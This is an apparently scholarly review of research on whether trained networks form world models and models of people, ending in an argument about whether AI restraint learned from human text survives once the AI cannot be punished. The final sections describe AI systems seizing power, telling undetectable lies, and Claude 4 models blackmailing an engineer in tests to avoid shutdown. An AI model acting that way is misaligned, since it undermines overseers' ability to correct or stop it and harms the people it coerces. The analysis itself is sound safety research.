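Checking whether a model makes legal moves can be a very poor test of whether it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has space left. A predictor that picks columns at random and represents nothing about the grid would still choose a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards.

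They therefore propose two measures based on longer continuations. Compression measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether it recognises continuations that are possible from one state but not from another.

They applied both to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the start and the destination, then the turns, such as "north" or "southeast". One network learned from shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The last two columns of the table show results when the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

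| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

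In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the turn that led to the destination from there.

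According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes mistakes because it misrepresents the taxi's position on this map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as heavily overlapping directions in its activation space. When a route is already long but the destination is still far away, which is rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. Another intersection can then have the strongest signal, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups still produce legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

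To check this explanation, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so losing track of position explains most of those errors. In a harder test with frequent detours away from the destination, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Much of the weakness that Vafa and colleagues found therefore remains, at least with this correction. The reply also doesn't answer the criticism of the other two networks, where Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with 90% accuracy for fewer than one intersection in five.

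The random-walk network comes closer to modelling an agent than the chess network does. Part of its activity represents the direction of the destination, and setting that part to north or south makes the taxi head that way. Removing it leaves the turns legal, but the taxi seldom reaches distant destinations. Another part controls whether the taxi wanders or goes straight there. The network has separate representations of where the taxi is, where it is going and how directly it travels. But the taxi never acts on a mistaken map, and the network never has to infer a goal from behaviour because the input states the destination.

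### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a trained network handles a new task rather than how well it performs its original one. In their inductive bias probe, they train the network a little further on a small set of invented answers that depend only on the true state of the system, then examine its answers to other inputs. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't read the network's activity. If the network's learning is organised around the true state, it should give matching answers to inputs that share a state.

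In their simplest example, a counter starts at the first of five positions on a line and moves left or right or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The experimenters give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to and m(x) is the network's answer, the two measures are

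R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB, for respecting state, is high when a network gives the same answer to sequences that lead to the same state. D-IB, for distinguishing state, is high when it often gives different answers to sequences that lead to different states. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

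On the five-position line, a transformer that always predicted legal moves scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. On Othello, a transformer whose moves were legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. A network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped on these measures. The trained networks tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves, probably because predicting the next move requires knowing only which moves are legal.

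However, in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues also found evidence that training on Othello had taught the transformer something useful about the board, even if a hundred arbitrary labels weren't enough to reveal it. When they trained the networks to identify which player had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

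Their best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where a planet would go next were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for short formulas to fit a set of numbers found a different wrong law in each of five samples of the predictions. One of them was

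F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers made the predictions with a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but the evidence doesn't require this. All five samples came from a single trained network, and when predictions follow no simple law, a search for simple formulas will return an arbitrary formula that changes with the sample. The safer conclusion is that predicting orbits almost perfectly did not give the network a representation of force that it could easily use for a new task.

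### Changing how the network is trained

Predicting an orbit doesn't require the idea of force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity, and a network can likewise fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and follow it to predict where the planet will go next. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that how a network receives its data helps determine whether it learns this method or one based on force.

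Liu and colleagues first found that the network in the orbit study had only partly learned which positions were close together. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the input did not show which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to handle errors in their own predictions. They then varied how many past positions each network was given, and used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse. The table gives R² for the probes, where 1 is a perfect fit.

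| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has everything in this equation except a, so it has to compute a. A network that sees 100 positions can fit the whole curve, and the networks with more history did predict more accurately. Lower loss therefore favoured the ellipse over the force.

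The same choice arises in predicting people, because a network could extend a clerk's long record of conduct instead of working from what the clerk now believes and stands to lose. Language models can use very long texts, which may make the record easier to fit, but a story often introduces a clerk in just three sentences, leaving the model hardly any record from which to predict what the clerk will do.

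Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to perform better when conditions change, but they didn't test this. They simplified the problem by giving every sun the same mass. They also didn't edit the representations of force to check whether the networks used them.

A change to the training objective can help too. Teoh and colleagues trained a network on the random taxi routes to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid routes when random turns replaced 75% of the network's choices from 85% to 95%. The hidden states needed about 53 dimensions instead of 160. Training a network to predict several tokens at once worked equally well on detours and needed about 58 dimensions, but its compression score of 0.64 was no better than ordinary training's. Teoh and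 colleagues' method also solved nearly all of the path-finding puzzles on which ordinary training teaches a network to guess the first step. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, though, it raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

### What carries over to language models

The game experiments refute the claim that next-token prediction can teach a network only surface statistics. The Othello and chess networks represented the board without ever being shown it, and used that representation to choose moves. But the taxi and orbit experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly without having an accurate model of what it predicts. A language model that continues stories about clerks sensibly could be like the network trained on shortest routes, which failed after a few wrong turns.

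Varied training data probably helps. A random walk through a city includes situations that a taxi on the shortest route never meets, such as having to recover from a mistake. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. The random data sets were also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference. There were 20 million random Othello games but only about 140,000 championship games, and Karvonen's chess network learned the board from 16 million purposeful games. Text about people mostly describes usual conduct, but fiction, court reports and advice columns include many departures from it.

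Text also differs from these data because it contains explanations. A list of turns doesn't include a map, but stories often include people's reasons for what they do, and textbooks include Newton's law. Language models can learn a rule from such statements as well as from examples, although they may not apply it. Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so this tested whether the models would recognise an unnamed quantity, not whether they knew the law.

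In the navigation study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was 0.21.

Differences in size make it harder to compare these networks with language models. The Othello network had 25 million parameters for a single board game, which left room for separate rules for each part of the board. A language model has to cover many subjects, so training should favour parts that the model can reuse, like the attention heads that handle both outdated beliefs and copied Python lists. But reuse can also make representations overlap and interfere with one another, as they did in the taxi network.

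The largest difference is that none of these networks had to predict people who want different things or are mistaken about the facts. The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, but a clerk's past conduct doesn't determine how guilty the clerk would feel. Researchers could narrow this gap by training a small network on simulated clerks who follow the earlier formula. The training data would include clerks with working cameras and either mild or strong guilt, and clerks with broken cameras and mild guilt, but none with broken cameras and strong guilt. A network that had learned how belief and guilt combine would predict that 27% of the clerks in the omitted group steal. A network that applied only what it had learned about broken cameras would predict 83%, and one that applied only what it had learned about strong guilt would predict 0.2%.

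## Predicting people in situations new to the model

Researchers can run a similar test with real people. They keep some situations out of a model's training data, have the model predict what people will do in them, and compare its predictions with what people did. If the rules or rewards differ enough from those in training, the comparison tests whether the model recomputes.

### Centaur and its held-out experiments

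Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a data set of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. Each transcript in the data set gives a participant's instructions, then goes through the session trial by trial. During training, the researchers scored Centaur only on the participants' choices, so it couldn't improve just by learning how experimenters word their instructions.

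Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing, along with several whole experiments. One of those whole experiments was a variant of the two-step task that used magic carpets instead of the spaceships in Psych-101. In the standard spaceship version, the player picks one of two ships and then looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other. If a ship lands on the other ship's usual planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats whatever brought a reward will take the same ship again, while one who considers where the ships usually go will switch.

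In another held-out experiment, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. Psych-101 has such tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. A further experiment tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

The table shows the typical probability that each predictor gave to the choices people made, calculated as a geometric mean from the average losses that Binz and colleagues report. The experiments offer different numbers of options, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

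| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur made the best predictions in every row. It also did well in six further experiments outside its training data, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

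Llama's results are more informative about next-token prediction, because it had no special training on experiments. On familiar experiments, it predicted people almost as well as cognitive models that psychologists had designed for each kind of task. When the task was changed to have three options, Llama easily beat the cognitive model, which transferred badly to the change.

These tests are weaker evidence of recomputing than they may seem. The magic carpet version changes the task's wording but keeps its rules, and a task with three options is similar to tasks with two or four. For nearly every prediction, the prompt also includes the participant's earlier choices. A model can use these to predict the next choice without working out what the participant believes or wants, much as a network can use 100 past positions in an orbit to predict the next one without computing the force. Predicting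 each participant's first choice after a change of rules would be a stricter test.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some of the games by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In the two-step task, some runs repeated rewarded choices, some took account of where each ship usually goes, and some mixed the two. People vary in the same way, so Centaur can imitate both people who consider the ships' usual destinations and people who don't. Centaur also had to predict other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about an artificial player with matched statistics. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player. So Centaur doesn't predict every kind of player equally well, but one would expect that of any model trained only on human choices.

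### Predicting without the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on statistical cues in the transcripts. They altered the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always choose J, or deleted everything except the choices.

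Centaur predicted people better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading ones. It beat them on two tasks when given only the choices. It did better with the real instructions than with any of the altered prompts, so it used the instructions to some extent. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand its instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

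The result with bare choices supports them, because a string of key presses doesn't show what the participant saw or won. The other two results are less damaging. In one of the tasks, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Even without the instructions, the transcript describes each tree and gives the points the participant would have won by planting it, so a careful reader could work out most of the task. The order to choose J is contradicted by the transcript. Once a participant has pressed another key, a good predictor should no longer predict that this person will follow the order. A fairer test would give the changed instructions to people as well, and check whether Centaur's predictions change as their behaviour does.

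Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had made a similar charge, and their study also covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested it more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then removed parts of the prompt for eight of them in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

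R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_full),

where k is the number of options and L is the average loss with the altered or the full prompt. Guessing among k options gives a loss of ln k, which is 0.69 for two options. If removing the instructions raised the loss from 0.50 to 0.53, R would be 0.84.

| What the models could read | Average R |
|---|---|
| The full prompt | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
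| Past choices, with placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points" for what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a minimal list of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only a little worse, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing what participants saw and won made them slightly worse than guessing. So these models, at least, weren't relying only on sequences of key presses. The negative scores don't show that past choices are uninformative, though. The models had never trained on prompts full of placeholders, and the unfamiliar text may have made them confidently wrong.

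Using rewards is also very different from using an agent model. A player who follows the reward-learning rule from the inspection game adjusts to every win and loss without considering anyone's beliefs. Psych-101 mostly covers how individuals learn and decide, so good predictions there are only weak evidence that a model can account for the clerk's false belief about the camera.

Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. On new participants in familiar experiments, their eight main models had nearly equal losses, between 0.51 and 0.54. On the unfamiliar experiments, losses ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better. Their advantage was almost as great after training on Psych-101 as before it. All fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best model without that training on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones. Training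 on human choices seems to have taught the smaller models mostly about particular experiments, while much of what carried over to new ones came from the original training on text.

### Absurd instructions and impossible memories

Other critics tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are roughly known. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025), a news report in *Science*, describes tests by the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt Centaur to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody should trust Centaur to generalise beyond its training data.

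These failures are directly relevant to recomputing. A forward model of a person has to include the person's limits, because they determine what the person can do regardless of the instructions. The digits were presumably still in Centaur's prompt, where it could read them back, but its predictions didn't account for a participant who couldn't. Liu and Ding criticized Centaur for ignoring an absurd order, whereas Bowers's group found that it went along with absurd demands. The two findings are compatible, since Centaur could do either without representing how a real participant would respond.

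Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also argue that Centaur's creators didn't test it severely, so it is unclear whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter most to psychological theories. They add that even correct predictions of behavior don't explain it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this second objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to retrieve as time passes. Centaur's method rules out almost nothing, because the same training would probably fit data from people whose memories did become easier to retrieve.

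That is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory of the human mind, but it matters less here. A language model that gave the right probability of theft for every clerk would have to recompute, even if psychologists learned nothing from it about how clerks think.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that other language models, given only a description of the two-step task's structure and no special training on it, could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur does. Da Pelo and colleagues argue from this that a good fit is not evidence of human-like mechanisms. The result also suggests that, on this task, general training plus a description can replace training on human choices.

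Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that when Centaur came out, Binz said it "needs to be externally validated by the research community". A later paper by Binz and a larger group, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), partly counters the criticism that Centaur can't generalise. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur's special training improved its fit to people by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The improvement is clear but modest, and it doesn't address the digits or the reaction times.

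### Post-training and the fit to human choices

The same paper introduced Psych-201, a data set of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Binz and colleagues used it to compare base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. In almost every comparison, the base model gave higher probability to what people did.

The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap is growing. For instruction training, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, newer base models fitted people better than older ones.

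The post-trained models' top choices matched people's less often than the base models' did, so post-training must change which choice a model favours. Overconfidence may also make the post-trained models' predictions worse, because people's choices vary, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will do badly even if that option is the most popular. But overconfidence alone would not make the top choices match less often. The gap was largest for tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

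This makes the many studies that test only assistants harder to interpret. If GPT-4o or o3 predicts people badly, its base model might have done somewhat better, so the failure is weak evidence about what models learn from next-token prediction. Yet base models did worse than instruction-trained ones on false-belief tests, where they had to answer questions. Post-training seems to improve a model's answers about people while making its own choices less like theirs. A researcher who wants to know what a model learned from text should test both versions and look at the probabilities as well as the answers. Post-training's effect on prediction is too small to explain the worst failures, such as o3 persuading only 6% of rational targets whose mental states were hidden.

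Binz and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts a person's behaviour better when it is given information about that person. Before each transcript, they added an interview containing whatever they had on the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The effect was small even in experiments on development, where age does affect behaviour.

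This may have happened because the changed facts about a person added little, rather than because the model failed to recompute from them. The transcript already shows what the participant has done so far, and 50 choices by a ten-year-old may be better evidence of how that child plays than the child's age. A person's age or nationality also doesn't establish what the person believes or wants in a particular game. A better test would look only at the first few choices, or replace the interview with a fact that should change the choice, such as "she has heard that the left-hand machine is broken".

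### A population of 883,320 games

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) went further in making situations new. It started with a game by Arad and Rubinstein in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, and economists call a player who makes it level 0. A level 1 player expects the other to ask for 20 and so asks for 19, a level 2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. Each level above 0 combines a belief about the other player with the goal of winning money, so it is a small agent model.

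When Arad and Rubinstein ran the game with 108 students, 32% chose 17, 30% chose 18 and 12% chose 19. GPT-4o, given no further instructions, chose 19 in 87% of runs.

Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts. In most of them, they told GPT-4o how many steps ahead it tends to think, as in "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They recorded how GPT-4o played with each prompt and found the mixture of prompts that best matched the students' play. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 got 47% of the weight, and the one for levels 0 to 5 got 34%. Most of the rest went to prompts that led GPT-4o to pick low numbers at random or take the largest guaranteed amount.

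A mixture can match one game by accident, so they checked it on two variants with different payments, in which people choose differently. It reduced the error of unprompted GPT-4o by 84% on one and 71% on the other. (The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the real one.)

They also put some deliberately silly alternatives through the same procedure. A mixture of historical figures, which ended up as 89% Julius Caesar, fitted even the original game poorly. A mixture of agents told to pick one fixed number fitted the original game perfectly but failed on the variants, because those agents kept giving the old numbers whatever the rules were, like the predictor that gives 3% whenever a clerk and a till come up.

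For the main test, Manning and Horton defined a population of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the basic payment, and the size and conditions of the bonus. In their example, players choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive two points less than that number, and both get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly six. Undercutting the other player by one no longer wins the bonus. If a level-0 player picks 14, a level-1 player should pick 8 and get 16 points, and a level-2 player who expects 8 should pick 14 and get 22. In other games, players win the bonus if their numbers match or add up to an even total. Almost none of these games can have appeared in GPT-4o's training text.

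Manning and Horton sampled 1,500 of the games and recruited 4,500 people to play one each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. They had fixed the mixture of prompts months earlier and didn't adjust it. They compared its predictions with those of unprompted GPT-4o and of two standard theories. One was Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The other was a cognitive-hierarchy model, in which level-0 players choose at random and everyone else responds to the mix of players at lower levels. To avoid predicting probabilities of zero, they assumed players choose at random 20% of the time, except in the cognitive-hierarchy model, which already includes random players.

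The middle column of the table shows how many times more probability the prompted agents gave to people's actual choices. The last column is 1.22, the prompted agents' advantage over uniform guessing, divided by each of these ratios.

| Alternative predictor | Advantage of the prompted agents | The alternative compared with uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Cognitive-hierarchy model | 1.48 | 0.82 |
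| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.22 | 1 |

The prompted agents predicted better than unprompted GPT-4o in 72% of the games, and better than each of the two theories in more than 60%. But all three alternatives predicted worse, on average, than giving every number the same probability, so the 1.54 figure is less impressive than it sounds.

Overconfidence could produce such a result. Suppose a game has ten options and a predictor always predicts the same one. With the allowance for random play, it gives that option a probability of 82% and each of the others 2%. It beats uniform guessing only if more than 43% of people choose the predicted option, which is a high share for a game where people disagree. Some of the prompted agents' advantage may therefore come from spreading their choices more widely.

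The prompted agents' accuracy can't all come from spreading choices evenly, since uniform guessing does that too and is less accurate. 24% of people chose the agents' top number, and 53% chose one of their top three, whereas guessing would achieve about 9% and 28%. However, none of the comparisons included a simple rule of thumb such as "people like the highest number", which might also beat guessing by a fair margin.

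### How much of the recomputing the prompt supplies

The prompts gave GPT-4o much of the answer. They described the steps people use to reason about one another and set how many steps each agent takes. The proportions of the different agents came from real people's choices in the original game. In the clerk example, this would be like telling a model that clerks weigh the fine against the money and that a third of them feel strong guilt.

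GPT-4o still had to apply all this to rules it had never seen. For each game, it had to identify which choice would seem obvious, then work out the best reply, and sometimes the best reply to that. Manning and Horton point out that no existing mechanical method reliably does this across such varied games, because the highest number isn't always the obvious choice. So the prompt supplied the beliefs and the general form of the forward model, and GPT-4o recomputed the predictions for each game. Earlier experiments show the same division. o3 chose its facts well once it was shown what a target knew and valued, and models predicted Mary's purchase better after a reminder that she didn't know about the mould.

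The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks its own model of how people reason. Without the special prompts, it was asked only to play the games, not to predict how people would play them. A good chess player asked for the best move won't suggest a beginner's blunder, even if they could predict it. The selected agents also reasoned in writing before they chose, which may account for part of their advantage, though written reasoning did little to help the Julius Caesar persona. An experimenter could separate these influences by asking GPT-4o what percentage of people will choose each number, with and without the theory, and with the same amount of written reasoning each time.

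### Expecting people to be too rational

Even when researchers do ask for forecasts, models can overestimate how rational people are. In 2024, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues found that when the leading models of the time predicted choices between gambles, their predictions were closer to a calculation of expected value than to what people chose. People similarly overestimate one another's rationality when they interpret decisions, and the models' interpretations agreed closely with theirs. A model could therefore have learned more about how people *explain* choices than about how they make them.

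This error is compatible with recomputing. In the formula for the clerk, it corresponds to setting κ, the noise in people's choices, too low. With κ at 50, the chance that a clerk with mild guilt steals rises from 3% to 83% when the clerk knows the camera is broken. With κ at 25, it rises from 0.1% to 96%. A predictor with κ at 25 therefore changes its forecast for the right reason and in the right direction, but by too much. It would also underestimate the chance that an unwatched clerk with strong guilt steals, at 12% instead of 27%. A predictor that only repeated usual conduct would change its forecast too little.

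Some models also play more strategically than people do. Wang and colleagues found this in rock-paper-scissors in 2026, and GPT-5's results against the computer opponents in the study by Sohail and colleagues are consistent with it. Other research from 2026 found that models choose goals differently from people. Both findings concern how models act, and a model could act quite unlike a person and still predict people accurately. The findings matter more for whether a model that learned from human text will share human restraint (see "What follows for restraint learned from human text").

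Researchers could measure the forecasting error with games like Manning and Horton's, in which the bonus varies from 1 to 20 points. A larger bonus should draw more people towards the choices that might win it. As the bonus grows, models' forecasts should shift more than people's choices do if the models overestimate how rational people are, and hardly shift if they rely on how people usually behave.

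## What follows for restraint learned from human text

People usually have several reasons not to cheat or seize power. Others can punish them, they will need others' help later, and they would feel guilty. Someone writing about a treasurer who leaves a club's savings alone may not say which of these reasons mattered most. An AI system trained on such accounts may learn to hold back too. Whether it would still hold back once nobody could punish it and it needed nobody's help depends on what it learned from those accounts.

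### Conduct, calculation and motives

A system that learns restraint from human text could copy only people's conduct. It would leave money alone in situations like those where treasurers usually do, but without representing why, so its restraint would be a surface regularity. It could instead copy the calculation that restraint is in one's interest, and hold back for as long as the likely punishment and the loss of other people's help outweigh the gain. Or it could copy motives that restrain people even when they face no punishment and don't depend on others, such as guilt, loyalty or having no wish for more power.

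In everyday use the three would be hard to tell apart. They come apart when circumstances change.

| What the system copied | Nobody can punish it and it needs nobody | The situation looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | It holds back if the situation still looks like the usual ones | It may cheat, even if somebody would punish it |
| Calculation | It stops holding back | It works out again whether holding back pays |
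| Motives | It holds back if the motives are strong enough | It holds back if it recognises the act as cheating |

### Why a good agent model might be the riskier inheritance

Suppose a system chooses its actions by predicting what a person would do in its position. If it has a good agent model, its predictions will reflect that many people refrain from cheating because they risk being punished or losing other people's help. A very capable AI system might face neither risk. It might be too hard to switch off for anyone to punish it, and it might be able to replace human help with copies of itself. Many people in that position would take what they wanted, so the system would predict this and do the same. A system that had only copied people's usual conduct would go on behaving well, like the predictor that predicts 3% of clerks will steal whether or not the camera works. On this argument,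 the more accurately a system models people, the less we can infer from its good behaviour under supervision about what it will do without supervision.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a similar argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The dialogue concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, not language models, but it raises a problem for any system that copies human motives. The pessimist uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, an image of being caught and feeling ashamed comes to mind. This image deters lying because being caught is at least slightly plausible. The pessimist argues that a far more capable AI could find lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would hold it back.

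If the pessimist is right, guilt isn't fully separate from punishment. In the till example, an unwatched clerk with strong guilt steals 27% of the time, but would steal 88% of the time if the guilt disappeared along with the risk of being caught.

The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues, and that some care how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, who can't catch them misbehaving. The pessimist answers that such pride needs occasional contact with real people who could disapprove, and that people with unchecked power often start behaving badly. Byrnes reports going back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real.

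### What an accurate model of people includes

The argument for risk overstates how calculating people are. In the two experiments described in *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017), participants could lie for money, and could first find out how much the truth would pay. A significant share told the truth without finding out. Some of them may only have been avoiding the effort, but they can't have been comparing the two payoffs. Among the participants who did find out, those who learned that the truth paid well lied less. An accurate agent model would have to cover both kinds of people and predict that changing the payoffs mainly affects those who check them.

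It would also have to include habit, as with a clerk who has never stolen in 30 years, and limited wants, since a treasurer who already has enough money would gain little by taking more. Byrnes's optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

This reply shows that recomputing needn't end in betrayal, but it isn't very reassuring about a system that behaves like a typical person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a large meta-study by Gerlach and colleagues, which found cheating rates of about 50% across common laboratory tasks. Most such studies use tasks in which nobody can detect an individual's lie. The sums are usually small, so the figure is weak evidence about seizing power. But even a system with a 1% chance of cheating at each safe opportunity would have a 63% chance of cheating at least once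 in 100 of them, if each choice were independent.

A safe AI may not need human motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safety depends mainly on motives for rejecting certain actions, such as deceiving the people in charge, and much less on whether an AI wants the same long-term future as we do. Such motives could be quite unlike a person's and still work, as long as they rule out dangerous actions in every situation the AI actually meets. Carlsmith thinks training on human text helps because it gives a model concepts such as honesty early on, making those concepts more likely to shape its motives. But a model can know what honesty is without caring about it. Carlsmith also accepts that an AI with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its motives don't rule out.

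### How copied conduct fails

A system that copies human restraint is safe only where it recognises that the situation calls for restraint. An AI system that has learned not to steal from tills and bank accounts may not connect this with quietly reserving a company's computers for itself. If the argument for risk is right, a system with a good model of agents would abandon restraint because it understood that it would no longer face consequences. A system that only copies conduct could abandon restraint without understanding the consequences, even while people could still punish it.

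Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, and the models' good conduct there did not carry over to the tests, where they acted through tools such as email.

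### From predicting people to acting

The argument for risk also assumes that a system does what it predicts a person would do. This is nearly true of a base model, because it writes what it predicts. If a developer connected a base model to a real bank account and gave it the opening of a story about an embezzler, its prediction of the embezzler's next step could move money.

A post-trained model can describe an embezzler in detail and still refuse to embezzle. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes post-training as making a model good at predicting what one character, the Assistant, would say. If so, the model's restraint depends on what it has learned about the Assistant, and it can learn that people often behave badly without learning that the Assistant does. The paper treats how reliably models stay in character as an open question.

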